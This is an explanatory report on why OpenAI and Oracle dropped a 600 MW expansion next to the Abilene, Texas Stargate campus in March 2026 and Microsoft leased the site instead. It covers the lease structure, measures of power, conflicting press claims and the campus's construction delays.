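# What the March 2026 change of tenants at the Abilene data center showed about OpenAI's demand for computing power and its relationship with Microsoft

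## What is the Abilene data center, and who builds, owns and uses it?

The Abilene data center is a campus of eight buildings in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trains and runs its AI models. OpenAI owns neither the buildings nor the computers. Crusoe, which builds data centers and leases them out, developed the campus with outside investors. Oracle, a software and cloud computing company, rents the buildings, owns the chips in them and sells the computing power to OpenAI. Oracle and OpenAI also considered taking more buildings on adjacent land. They dropped that plan in March 2026, and Microsoft leased the site from Crusoe instead. Press and analysts took the swap as evidence that OpenAI wanted less computing power, lacked money for its plans, or was becoming less close to Microsoft. Whether the swap can support any of these readings depends first on what the companies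 had already promised one another.

### Stargate

The campus is the first site of Stargate, a program to build AI data centers in the United States. On January 21, 2025, OpenAI and the Japanese investment company SoftBank presented Stargate as a new company that would invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately (OpenAI, *Announcing The Stargate Project*). The initial equity was to come from SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. Microsoft had a smaller role as one of several technology partners.

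That announcement gave no figure for electrical power, the industry's usual measure of a data center's size. The second target, 10 gigawatts (GW; one gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, or MW), appears in OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (July 2025), which describes the January commitment as $500 billion for 10 GW. By then OpenAI had also changed what it meant by Stargate, using the name for its "AI infrastructure platform", which covered separate partnerships with Oracle, SoftBank and the cloud company CoreWeave.

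The change of meaning matters at Abilene because the Stargate company has no financial involvement in the campus, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the news site The Decoder. The $500 billion is a target for what many companies might spend together, so one site can gain or lose a tenant without any money entering or leaving a common fund. Epoch AI, a research organization, tracks data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements. In April 2026 its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven US sites with more than 9 GW of planned capacity, of which only Abilene was running.

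### From the land to the chips

Lancium, an energy infrastructure company, owns the land. The Development Corporation of Abilene (2025), the city's economic development body, described Lancium as owner and master developer of the wider campus, with a 200 MW substation in place and a 1 GW substation under construction. Lancium leases part of the land to Crusoe and supplies the site's connection to the grid. Norton Rose Fulbright (2024), Crusoe's law firm, called the contract a ground lease, which means the tenant puts up its own buildings.

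In October 2024, Crusoe (2024) announced a $3.4 billion joint venture with Blue Owl Capital, an asset manager, and Primary Digital Infrastructure, a data center investment firm, to fund the first two buildings. The following May, Crusoe (2025) announced a second phase that added six buildings and brought the venture to $15 billion. Much of this is debt. JPMorgan Chase arranged a $2.3 billion construction loan for the first phase, about two thirds of the initial $3.4 billion, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing for Development* (2025). The venture must repay its lenders and deliver finished buildings with power and cooling to its tenant.

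The tenant signed a lease before most of the data center was built. Crusoe said in October 2024 that the first two buildings were already "100% long-term leased to a Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant", meaning a company that runs cloud computing on a very large scale. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025) uses almost the same wording for all eight buildings. Neither firm named the tenant. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle has reportedly placed an order for $40 billion in Nvidia AI*, again relaying the Financial Times, identified it as Oracle and said the lease runs for 15 years. Oracle owes the venture rent for that period, and the expected rent makes it reasonable for a bank to lend against a half-built data center.

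Oracle equips the buildings. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, gave figures of about 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, which are from the Blackwell generation, at a cost of around $40 billion. Unlike the leases above it, OpenAI's contract with Oracle is for the use of computers, which Oracle provides through its cloud business, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure. In September 2025, Crusoe announced that the first phase was running on this service (Crusoe, 2025).

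Raffetto (2025), in *Crusoe Begins Second Phase of Abilene Data Center, Adding Six Buildings*, reported that Oracle originally planned to sublease the site to Microsoft, which would have provided the computing power to OpenAI.

Press accounts that name an "owner" of the Abilene data center can mean any of several companies. Lancium owns the land, and the venture of Crusoe and its investors owns the buildings. Oracle owns the chips, which is why Epoch AI's database lists it as the owner. OpenAI refers to "our Stargate I site" but doesn't own the land, the buildings or the chips.

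### Who bears the loss if a company leaves

The order of the contracts largely settles who would end up with an empty building. Termination fees, guarantees and prepayments can shift part of the loss, but the starting position is this:

| If this company leaves | The loss falls first on | What they still have |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oracle | The leased buildings, the chips, and rent to pay for the rest of the 15 years |
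| Oracle | Crusoe and its investors, then their lenders | Buildings without a tenant, construction loans, and ground rent to pay |
| Crusoe, before the buildings are ready | Oracle and the venture's lenders | Chips with nowhere to run, and loans against unfinished buildings |

Oracle acknowledges the risk in the first row. In the risk factors of its *Annual Report* (2026), Oracle warned that if key customers cannot pay, it could be "locked into multi-year commitments for excess data center space". It also said that its leases typically do not match its customer contracts in length or price. TechRadar reported that by the end of November 2025 Oracle had $248 billion of further lease commitments, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years, while OpenAI has described its largest agreement with Oracle in terms of spending over five years.

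Oracle also has the most capital at stake. For the first two buildings, Epoch AI estimates that computing hardware cost $5.4 billion, about 70% of the total, and that everything else, including land, construction, electrical equipment and cooling, cost $2.4 billion. The Financial Times figures, $40 billion for chips and $15 billion for the site, give a similar share, although they total far more than Epoch AI's estimate of $31.2 billion for the whole campus. If OpenAI left, Oracle could look for another customer for the same machines, and its loss would depend on how quickly it found one and at what price.

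None of this applies to a building that nobody has leased. A company that is still negotiating owes no rent and can withdraw, in which case the developer has to find another tenant for the land.

### How to measure the campus

Published figures for Abilene often seem to contradict one another, mostly because they mix two measures of power. IT power is what reaches the servers, network equipment and data storage. Facility power is everything the site can draw, including cooling and lighting, so it is always larger. Epoch AI finds that facility power exceeds IT power by 20–50% across the 96 AI data centers in its database. Both measures are capacities. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, because machines are sometimes idle or under maintenance.

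The first two buildings at Abilene have 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power, a ratio of about 1.4. At 103 MW each, all eight buildings have 824 MW of IT power. Multiplying by the same ratio gives about 1,150 MW of facility power, close to the 1.2 GW that Crusoe advertises for the campus. The later buildings are the same size as the first two, though Crusoe's announcements make them look much larger by giving IT power for the first two ("200+ megawatts") and facility power for all eight (1.2 GW).

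A site's power capacity alone doesn't determine how much computing it can do, because newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI therefore measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (an earlier and very common model) that would match the site's capacity. It converts between chips by their maximum rate of 8-bit operations (simple arithmetic on low-precision numbers) per second. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates the full campus at about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, or 2.02 × 10²¹ such operations per second. This November 2026 figure includes the last two buildings, based on an extrapolation from the pace of earlier ones.

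The number of chips behind that estimate is much lower. Crusoe wrote in May 2025 that each building would operate up to 50,000 "NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". An NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips, so this would literally mean 3.6 million chips per building, far more than 103 MW could run. Epoch AI takes the number to mean 50,000 chips, which across eight buildings gives the 400,000 that the Financial Times reported. Each chip then counts as roughly two and a half H100s and has about 2 kilowatts of IT power, including its share of the power for networking and storage.

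### The 4.5 GW agreement and the possible 600 MW

On July 22, 2025, OpenAI announced that it and Oracle had agreed to develop 4.5 GW of additional Stargate capacity in the United States. OpenAI wrote that this, together with the Abilene campus, would bring the capacity under development to over 5 GW, enough to run more than 2 million chips. The announcement did not name the new sites.

On September 23, OpenAI (2025) announced five new sites and valued the July agreement at more than $300 billion over five years. Oracle was to develop three of the sites, in Shackelford County, Texas; Doña Ana County, New Mexico; and a Midwest location later identified as being in Wisconsin. SoftBank was to develop the other two, in Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas. In addition to these five sites, OpenAI mentioned "an additional potential expansion of 600 megawatts near the flagship Stargate site"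 in Abilene. It wrote that this expansion and Oracle's three sites together "can deliver over 5.5 gigawatts".

The wording describes an option. OpenAI named no developer or tenant for the 600 MW, gave no date for it and mentioned no lease. By contrast, Crusoe and Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that advised Blue Owl, had been explicit about the lease on the original buildings. The 600 MW also wasn't needed to reach the 4.5 GW in the July agreement, since Oracle's three new sites would come to more than 4.9 GW without it. The totals are loose, though. OpenAI's 5.5 GW and the 1.5 GW it gave for SoftBank's sites already make 7 GW, yet the overall figure of "nearly 7 gigawatts" was supposed to include the original campus and the CoreWeave projects too. The totals seem to describe what OpenAI hoped to build, and are a poor guide to which contracts existed.

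Fortune (2025), covering the September event, left out this qualification and described an expansion in Abilene "on another site which will draw 600 megawatts". Readers who remembered that description would have seen the March 2026 news as the cancellation of a settled project. Reuters, in a story published by The Manila Times as *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan* (2026), again called it a "potential expansion" and cited a Bloomberg report that negotiations had dragged on, which is consistent with a lease that nobody had signed.

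The word "expansion" has been used for two different projects. The "expansion" that the Development Corporation of Abilene announced in March 2025, under the name Project Radiance, enlarged the original campus from two buildings to as many as eight. Oracle leases those buildings and OpenAI uses them. The 600 MW expansion concerned separate land next to them, and Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* treats it as a separate data center, with Microsoft as owner and user.

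The size of the plan OpenAI gave up is also uncertain, because OpenAI did not specify whether the 600 MW was IT power or facility power. Epoch AI puts Microsoft's site at 900 MW of facility power and projects 672 MW of IT power. If OpenAI meant IT power, its 600 MW would correspond to 720 to 900 MW of facility power, and its plan could have been nearly as large as the one Microsoft took on. Epoch AI's timeline for the site begins with land clearing, in an entry for November 2, 2025, but a developer can clear land before it has a tenant, so the entry is not evidence of a lease.

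## What was reported, denied and confirmed in March 2026?

On March 6, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had given up the 600 MW expansion in Abilene. OpenAI soon confirmed that it had dropped the plan, but Oracle called the coverage false. By the end of the month, Crusoe was preparing the site for Microsoft. These statements seem contradictory mainly because the people making them used "Abilene", "the site" and "planned capacity" for different buildings.

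### The first reports

The original story, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) by Brody Ford, Ed Ludlow and Dina Bass, reported that the companies scrapped the expansion "after negotiations dragged over financing and OpenAI's changing needs". It cited people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because the talks were private. They also said that Meta was considering the site and that Nvidia had helped Meta's discussions with Crusoe. According to *Oracle, OpenAI Scrap Texas AI Data Center Expansion Plans; Meta Eyes Site*, Stocktwits' summary of the Bloomberg story, Oracle and Crusoe also disagreed over reliability in Abilene.

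Much of the later commentary rests on the vague phrase about financing and needs. The financing could be OpenAI's, Oracle's or Crusoe's. A company whose needs have changed may want less computing power, or the same amount in another place, at another date or with other chips. Stocktwits paraphrased the needs as OpenAI's "evolving demand forecasts", which suggests much more strongly that the company expects less business.

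Reuters followed the same day with its own source in *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan, Bloomberg News reports* (Babu and Singh, 2026). The source said that the 600 MW would now go to one of the other campuses under construction, that two of the eight original buildings at Abilene were running, and that the 4.5 GW agreement remained on track. This supports Bloomberg's report that the Abilene expansion was dropped. It also suggests that OpenAI still wanted the capacity, although the evidence comes from one unnamed person.

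A few days later, Anissa Gardizy gave a more detailed timeline in The Information's *The Real Reason OpenAI Walked Away From an Oracle Stargate Expansion in Abilene*. OpenAI had declined to expand in Abilene several weeks before the Bloomberg story. Oracle still planned to take the extra buildings for a different AI customer, according to someone involved in the talks, and dropped that plan only "last weekend". That was probably the weekend of February 28, because Bloomberg reported the end of the plan the following Friday.

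If Gardizy's source was right, OpenAI and Oracle withdrew at different times, and OpenAI's decision alone did not free the site for Microsoft. Their reasons may also have differed. Changing needs would explain why OpenAI left, and financing might explain why Oracle could not continue without it, but no one involved said so publicly in March.

Other outlets made the news sound bigger as they repeated it. Tom's Hardware reported in its headline that OpenAI's "massive Stargate data center" was canceled, although the text explained that the 4.5 GW program continued. Computing's *Oracle and OpenAI Texas AI datacentre expansion stalls amid financing concerns* treated the collapse of the talks as further evidence that AI companies were propping up infrastructure spending by financing one another in a circle. The technology writer M.G. Siegler took the reporting to mean that OpenAI preferred a site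 designed only for newer chips. Gardizy wrote that people in finance were asking whether demand for AI computing was cooling, and answered that it was not.

### OpenAI's confirmation

Soon after the Bloomberg story, Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, wrote on X that the company had considered expanding the flagship site further but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". O'Brien (2026) quoted the post later that month in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*, an Associated Press story carried by Fortune. Katti also said that OpenAI had more than half a dozen sites under development in the United States, including one with Oracle in Wisconsin.

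Katti's statement is the best evidence from March that OpenAI dropped the expansion, because it came from a named OpenAI executive. It is weaker evidence of the reason, because an executive would naturally prefer to describe a failed negotiation as a choice. The two are also hard to tell apart from outside, since a company can choose another site because it could not get acceptable terms at the first one.

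The passages O'Brien quotes also do not identify the sites that would receive the capacity. OpenAI already had several large campuses planned, so putting "that additional capacity" in other locations could mean enlarging one of them by 600 MW. It could also mean using space that OpenAI had already counted in its plans, which would make the total smaller than it would have been with the Abilene expansion.

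### Oracle's posts and Bloomberg's reply

Oracle responded on X early on Monday, March 9. It called recent media activity about the Abilene site "false and incorrect" but did not identify an article or outlet. Capacity's *Oracle denies it’s abandoned Texas AI data centre expansion* (2026) reproduces most of the rest of the post. Oracle wrote that it and Crusoe were "operating in lockstep", that two buildings were "completely operational" and that the rest of the campus was on track. It said it had also "completed leasing for the additional 4.5GW" it had promised OpenAI, and that it continuously evaluates sites around the world.

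Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* points out that Oracle did not mention the expansion and that none of the statements addresses whether it had dropped the lease for it. The statements concern the original campus and the 4.5 GW agreement, and Bloomberg had not reported that either was in doubt.

Ludlow replied on X shortly afterward and withdrew nothing, although Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) describes the reply as a correction. Ludlow wrote that Oracle and OpenAI "are not moving ahead with the planned expansion lease", while their separate 4.5 GW agreement "remains on track", with further projects that included a site near Detroit. Ludlow introduced this passage with "From our story", so Bloomberg's article had apparently distinguished the lease from the wider agreement before Oracle complained.

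Oracle's specific statements and Bloomberg's main claim can therefore all be true. Oracle could finish the eight original buildings, lease other sites for the full 4.5 GW and still drop plans for two more buildings next door. The statement about leasing fits Bloomberg's account well, since the 4.5 GW agreement had never depended on the extra 600 MW.

The omission is some evidence that Oracle no longer planned to lease the expansion site. Oracle was due to publish quarterly results the next day, and investors were worried about the Abilene reports. If it still had that plan, it could have refuted Bloomberg completely by saying so. Tom's Hardware suggests that Oracle responded so forcefully because shareholders were already suing it over disclosures about its data centers. Such a lawsuit would also give Oracle a reason to be careful with facts, which makes its specific claims more credible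 and the omission stronger evidence.

The accounts do conflict on whether relations between Oracle and Crusoe were strained. Bloomberg's sources said they were, and Oracle said the two companies were in "lockstep." Business partners can quarrel over reliability and keep building on schedule, but Oracle was plainly denying that there was a quarrel. Neither side offered evidence that an outsider could check.

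Oracle posted again early on Tuesday, March 10. It wrote that the flagship site "remains on schedule, with 200MW already operational", and that any claim of a delay to "the planned capacity at this site" was inaccurate (Malik, 2026, *Oracle Says Flagship Data Center Expansion On Track*). The 200 MW matches the IT power of the first two of the original buildings. Oracle also wrote that its data centers can house several generations of hardware, which answered a theory that the extra buildings would have come too late for newer chips.

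The second post also did not mention the expansion lease. Oracle denied a delay, whereas Bloomberg had reported that the companies had abandoned a plan. If "planned capacity" meant the 1.2 GW of the original campus, the denial did not apply to the neighboring land.

Some readers took the posts to mean more than Oracle had written. Capacity's headline said Oracle had denied abandoning the expansion, and Malik reported that Oracle had "clarified" that the expansion was on track. The 4.5 GW agreement covers sites in several states, but Malik's article places all of it in Abilene. That is one source of the error, because a reader who believes the article will naturally take Oracle's leasing of "the additional 4.5GW" as proof that the Abilene expansion was going ahead. Oracle's shares rose 2% in early trading on Tuesday, which Malik attributed to the clarification. If that was the cause, some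 investors were reacting to an assurance that Oracle had not given.

### The forged LinkedIn post

By March 9 people were sharing a screenshot that seemed to settle the dispute in Bloomberg's favor. It showed a LinkedIn post under the name Michael Su that gave an insider's account of the Abilene talks. Some people sharing it described Su as an OpenAI employee, others as someone connected with Crusoe.

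The technology writer Ed Zitron called the post "more than likely fake" on Bluesky, a social network. According to Tom's Hardware, he cited a deepfake scanner's result, a profile address that read "michaelsermon", and the lack of any verifiable record that such a person had worked at the companies listed. The first two are weak evidence, since automated scanners make mistakes and LinkedIn members can choose their own profile addresses. The missing work history is more serious because the post's value depended entirely on its author's job. The profile later disappeared, no company authenticated the post, and Tom's Hardware treats it as a confirmed forgery.

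The forgery doesn't weaken Bloomberg's report, which came out first and drew on the reporters' own sources. But it is a reason to distrust any colorful detail about the talks that can't be traced to a news organization or a named person, because people who already believe a true report are less likely to check a false document that agrees with it.

### Microsoft takes the site

On March 24, Bloomberg reported, again from people familiar with the situation, that Microsoft had agreed to rent the project from Crusoe after Oracle and OpenAI withdrew from talks to occupy it. Bloomberg put the capacity at roughly 700 MW. Babu (2026), in *Microsoft to rent Texas data center dropped by Oracle and OpenAI*, relayed the story for Reuters and added that, according to a source familiar with the matter, OpenAI's existing agreements with Oracle had not changed. A Microsoft spokesperson had nothing to share.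 In a later version of the story, Babu wrote that Oracle had declined to comment and that Crusoe had not responded.

The source's comment about existing agreements doesn't contradict Bloomberg's story, although Babu introduced it with "however". Existing agreements include the contract for the original campus and the 4.5 GW agreement, but not the expansion, which Oracle (2025), like OpenAI, had announced only as "potential". The companies could therefore drop the expansion without changing any contract.

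The source's comment therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI's plans were unchanged. Reuters' March 6 source had addressed the plans themselves, saying that the 600 MW was moving to another campus. Together, the two comments describe a change of plan within unchanged contracts. Reuters identified neither source, so they could be the same person, and their comments can't be counted as two independent confirmations.

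Crusoe (2026) publicly confirmed the new tenant on Friday, March 27, announcing a 900 MW campus for Microsoft next to the original one, with two buildings and an on-site power plant. The announcement quoted Noelle Walsh, who runs Microsoft's cloud operations. The site's planned IT power of 672 MW probably explains Bloomberg's figure of roughly 700 MW.

Crusoe presented the project as new. Its announcement does not mention Oracle, OpenAI or the abandoned talks, and gives no terms for Microsoft's tenancy. The link between the project and those talks comes from Bloomberg's sources and from O'Brien, who reported that Microsoft was taking over a project that OpenAI had declined. Fortune's headline for O'Brien's story went further, calling the move "a telling sign of how far they've drifted apart".

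### Grading the evidence

In the table, "on the record" means that a named person or a company made the claim publicly, whether or not anyone outside the company checked it.

| Claim | Who made it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dropped the expansion and chose other locations for the capacity | Katti, for OpenAI | On the record |
| Work on the original campus was continuing, with two buildings running | Oracle | On the record |
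| Oracle had completed leasing for the 4.5 GW agreement | Oracle | On the record |
| Crusoe was developing two more buildings for Microsoft | Crusoe, with a Microsoft executive | On the record |
| Talks dragged over financing and OpenAI's changing needs | People familiar with the matter, to Bloomberg | Unnamed sources |
| Oracle and Crusoe were at odds over reliability | People familiar with the matter, to Bloomberg | Unnamed sources; Oracle denied it |
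| Oracle wanted the site for another customer after OpenAI declined | Someone involved in the talks, to The Information | Unnamed source |
| The 600 MW would go to another campus already under construction | One source, to Babu and Singh | Unnamed source; Katti confirmed the move in general terms |
| OpenAI's existing agreements with Oracle had not changed | One source, to Babu | Unnamed source |
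| AI companies were propping up spending with circular financing | Computing | Inferred |
| OpenAI preferred a site designed only for newer chips | Siegler | Inferred from press reports |
| OpenAI and Microsoft had drifted apart | Fortune's headline | Inferred |

Oracle's withdrawal is harder to classify as confirmed than OpenAI's. Katti spoke only for OpenAI, and Oracle did not acknowledge giving up the expansion lease in any of the March statements quoted here. The claim that it did comes from unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg and Gardizy, but Crusoe's announcement makes it very hard to doubt, because Oracle cannot have leased buildings that Crusoe is putting up for Microsoft.

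The role of money is much less certain. Bloomberg's sources mentioned financing, but the wording that other outlets repeated did not make clear who could not pay or who would not lend. *How OpenAI Kills Oracle*, in Zitron's newsletter Where's Your Ed At, later cited a Wall Street Journal report that lenders were uncomfortable funding more capacity for Oracle. If so, the difficulty was with Oracle's credit, but the March statements did not show this.

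The inferences about demand and about Microsoft have the least support. Computing and Gardizy started from the same Bloomberg story and reached nearly opposite views of the AI market. Deciding between them requires knowing OpenAI's total planned capacity before and after it dropped the site, which Katti's post did not give.

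## Did OpenAI's original Abilene campus go ahead as planned?

The original campus kept its planned size, chip owner and user, but fell behind schedule. In March 2026, two of its eight buildings were running. Oracle denied any delay that month, and Reuters' source said existing agreements had not changed. The target for all eight buildings was mid-2026, but Oracle had delivered only six to OpenAI by September 10 and still described the campus as "nearly complete" on November 20.

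Giving up the expansion did not shrink the original eight-building campus. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes Oracle co-CEO Clay Magouyrk as saying on the September 10 earnings call that the six delivered buildings accounted for 618 MW, or 75% of total capacity. That makes the total 824 MW, as originally planned, so Reuters' source was right about the campus's scope. OpenAI also kept using the site and, according to Magouyrk, trained its GPT-6 Astra model there.

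### How Epoch AI dates the buildings

The schedule is harder to check because outsiders can't see how many chips are running inside a building. The most detailed public record is Epoch AI's timeline for the campus.

Epoch AI has a model that estimates a data center's power from its cooling equipment, which works because computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. At Abilene, Crusoe had already put the power of each building at 103 MW, so the main uncertainty is when each one began operating.

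To estimate those dates, Epoch AI checks images for finished roofs, chillers (the large cooling units beside each building) and the kind of vehicles parked outside. It then compares the images with filings to the Texas licensing regulator that give expected completion dates for interior work. In September 2025, cars were neatly parked next to building 1, but trucks and construction equipment were still at building 2. Epoch AI concluded that only building 1 was fully operational, although Crusoe had just announced that the whole first phase was live.

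| Date | Buildings running | IT power | Main basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | Satellite image and Crusoe's announcement |
| December 24, 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | Completion date in a filing, consistent with images |
| March 24, 2026 | 2 | 206 MW | Satellite image: buildings 3 and 4 look complete, but few cars are parked there |
| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | Estimate: one month after an Oracle post |
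| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | Oracle's statement |
| November 1, 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | Extrapolation from earlier buildings |

The later dates rely much less on images than the earlier ones. In late July, Epoch AI could see that buildings 5 to 8 had roofs and complete structures, but it counted only four buildings as running because interior work was continuing. It added buildings 5 and 6 in September based on what Oracle said, so its 618 MW figure is not an independent check on Oracle's.

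Epoch AI also had to assume that "delivered" meant installed and ready to use. Magouyrk said on the same call that customer acceptance at Abilene now took only 24 hours, which supports this assumption. OpenAI would be unlikely to accept machines that did not work, so the six buildings were probably usable by then.

### The correction of April 22

In mid-April, Epoch AI published an estimate that 0.6 GW was running at Abilene. It withdrew the estimate five days later because a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW was operational on April 22, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Epoch AI went back to counting two buildings as operational and moved its dates for buildings 3 and 4 from April 1 to late May, and for buildings 7 and 8 from July to November.

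The correction mixes two measures of power, IT power and facility power. Oracle's 200 MW is IT power, which Epoch AI converts to about 300 MW of facility power. The 600 MW that Epoch AI now expected in late May is facility power and corresponds to the 412 MW of IT power in its timeline. The correction therefore halved the estimate of what was running, although comparing 200 MW directly with 600 MW would suggest an error of a factor of three.

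Later evidence suggests that the correction was right, and if anything too small. The correction relied on one sentence from Oracle, which was weak evidence for such a large change, particularly since Oracle had used almost the same words on March 10 and could have been repeating an old figure. But in June, Oracle's *From the Q4 Earnings Call* put the share of Abilene's capacity delivered so far at 42%, or about 346 MW. Two buildings would be 25% and four would be 50%, so Oracle had gone well beyond the first two buildings but had not finished the fourth. Epoch AI adds a whole building at a time, while Oracle installs racks gradually, which probably explains most of the difference.

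Oracle's chip deliveries suggest something similar. The campus had received more than 96,000 GB200 chips by the time Oracle reported its December 2025 results, according to Converge Digest's *Oracle Delivers Big AI Numbers but with Escalating Capex and Guidance Pressure*. Oracle delivered 131,000 chips there between June and August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter, according to Magouyrk, whom Constellation Research quotes. This implies that about 69,000 were delivered from March to May. The three numbers add up to 296,000, close to the 300,000 that six buildings would hold at 50,000 each.

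This leaves only a few thousand chips for December to February. The calculation is rough, because it uses rounded figures and assumes every building holds the same number of chips, but it suggests that Oracle filled the second building around the end of 2025 and then added almost no chips until the third was ready. Oracle's March posts came at the end of that lull.

### Missed dates and Oracle's denial

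Cleanview, a research company that tracks energy and data center projects, compared the site's progress with its building permits in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (June 2026). It found that Crusoe began buildings 3 and 4 in March 2025 and planned to finish them in March 2026. They were still not online in June, according to a Crusoe press release that Cleanview cites. Judging by Oracle's 42% figure, part of this space may already have been in use by then, but both accounts are consistent with a delay of two to three months.

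Buildings 3 and 4 took roughly 15 months to build, which is not especially slow. Cleanview writes that Crusoe finished the first two buildings in 12 months, faster than any other project it has measured, but building 2 took about 15 months if Epoch AI is right that it was not fully running until late December. The permit dates therefore seem to have assumed that Crusoe could repeat the pace of its fastest building.

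Permit dates are forecasts, so a developer can miss one without breaking a promise to its tenant. When Oracle wrote on March 10 that the site was on schedule, it may have been referring to a later date in its contract with OpenAI. Oracle was correct that 200 MW was operational.

The denial is much harder to reconcile with the public target for the whole campus. The *Oracle OAI Data Center Fact Sheet* (September 2025), from Rep. Arrington's office, gave mid-2026 as the expected completion date for the seven buildings not yet running. Tom's Hardware repeated the target in March 2026 for the remaining six. Two weeks after Oracle's denial, Epoch AI found that building 6 still had no chillers and that building 8 looked about as far along as building 3 had in September. Building 3 had needed roughly eight more months from that stage.

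Outsiders could still have believed Oracle in March, because Epoch AI also expected the last buildings in July. It held that view until it reviewed them in April. But Oracle had much better information about progress inside the buildings. By June, Oracle was promising the rest of Abilene only "in the subsequent quarters".

In June, OpenAI had fewer than half of the working computers it needed. But all eight buildings had roofs and finished structures by late July, so Crusoe came close to the target if "complete" meant only the structures.

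### The comparison with Amazon's site in Indiana

Cleanview compares Abilene with an 18-building data center that Amazon built in New Carlisle, Indiana, for Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. Work on both sites began around the same time. According to Cleanview's analysis of satellite images, Amazon finished its first 500 MW in June 2025 and passed 1 GW in March 2026, which Cleanview puts at five times Abilene's capacity at the time.

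Amazon was far ahead of Abilene, but the ratio depends on how Amazon's gigawatt was measured. If it is IT power, Amazon had five times Abilene's IT power. If it is facility power, the comparable figure for Abilene is 288 MW, and the ratio is about three and a half.

Cleanview's dates don't support its claim that the delays at Abilene allowed Anthropic and its partners to reach a gigawatt first. Amazon passed 1 GW in March 2026, and Abilene was not due to reach full capacity until the middle of the year. Amazon would have been first even if Crusoe and Oracle had met every target, although the delays lengthened its lead.

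Cleanview argues more broadly that OpenAI's partners lost time by building their own power plants, while Amazon used the grid. Abilene only partly fits this argument. Crusoe obtained a permit for a 360 MW gas plant there in six days, but the site also has a grid connection, and Epoch AI judged that the existing 200 MW substation was enough for the first two buildings. The gas plant looked complete from above on March 24, when buildings 3 and 4 were still not fully operational. Its construction therefore probably did not delay them that spring, though the plant may still have needed testing. The new 1 GW substation looked nearly complete in January and complete in July, so a late grid connection is another possible cause of the delay.

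### The winter outage

In early 2026, winter weather disrupted parts of the liquid cooling system and forced several buildings that were already running offline for multiple days, according to the Bloomberg report described in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled*. Racks of Blackwell chips produce too much heat for air cooling alone, so they have to shut down if the liquid stops circulating.

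Only two buildings were running that winter, so "several" can hardly mean more than two. If both went down, OpenAI temporarily lost the whole campus. Cleanview, citing The Information, describes a more persistent problem, with faults in both power and cooling equipment taking the site offline "for days at a time". It also quotes an OpenAI engineer who told The Information that Crusoe's "fail and iterate" strategy "has definitely not been cheap".

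Besides the reported friction between Oracle and Crusoe, TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* reported that the outage had damaged relations between OpenAI and Crusoe. The outage may have made Oracle or OpenAI less willing to take more buildings from Crusoe, and TechRadar suggests that it contributed to OpenAI's decision to look elsewhere.

The outage affected buildings that Crusoe had already finished, so there is little reason to blame it for the late ones. Capacity figures don't account for such outages, however. Epoch AI's 206 MW for that winter is the power of the installed computers, and on some days OpenAI could use little or none of it.

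### The last two buildings

Nobody has publicly confirmed that buildings 7 and 8 are running. Epoch AI arrived at its date of November 1 by assuming that building 8 would follow the same schedule as building 3. Building 8 looked in March the way building 3 had looked the previous September, seven months before building 3 became operational in April. But Epoch AI's timeline now has building 3 becoming operational in late May, which makes the gap eight months and would move the date for building 8 to late November.

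The pace of chip deliveries suggests a similar date. The last two buildings need about 100,000 chips. At the summer's rate of 131,000 a quarter, Oracle would take about ten weeks to install them, finishing around November 19 if it started on September 10. This assumes that Crusoe had both buildings ready in time, but Oracle gave no date for them on its September call.

Oracle's description of the campus as "nearly complete" on November 20 fits these later estimates better than it fits Epoch AI's. Oracle was trying to reassure investors about its funding, so it had good reason to announce a finished campus if it had one. But "nearly complete" is vague, and Oracle may have had only a few racks left to install, or most of a building. If it delivers the rest by the end of December, the campus will reach full capacity about six months late.

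## Would the extra buildings have come too late for the chips OpenAI wanted?

The extra buildings would have come too late for Blackwell chips, but not for the next generation, Rubin, which OpenAI reportedly wanted. Bloomberg's sources had blamed the failed talks partly on OpenAI's changing needs, which The Information and CNBC each described on March 9. The expansion site would have no power for about a year, and by then Nvidia would be selling Rubin. The delay is a good reason to refuse another 600 MW of Blackwell, but a weaker reason to refuse the site, because Microsoft will probably fill it with Rubin chips.

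### The reported power date

According to Tom's Hardware, The Information presented the wait for power as the "real reason" OpenAI walked away. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas*, which credits Bloomberg, adds that Oracle had pushed OpenAI to take six more buildings. Both companies decided against the expansion because the power was at least a year away, and OpenAI planned to buy Rubin chips for a different data center.

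CNBC relied on one person familiar with the matter, who said OpenAI wanted clusters with newer Nvidia chips. Its story, reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Walking Away From Expanding Its Stargate Data Center With Oracle*, confusingly mentions the current site's Blackwell chips and the missing power in the same sentence. This makes it sound as if the original campus had no electricity, although two of its buildings were already running. Malik's summary makes clear that the delay concerned the additional capacity.

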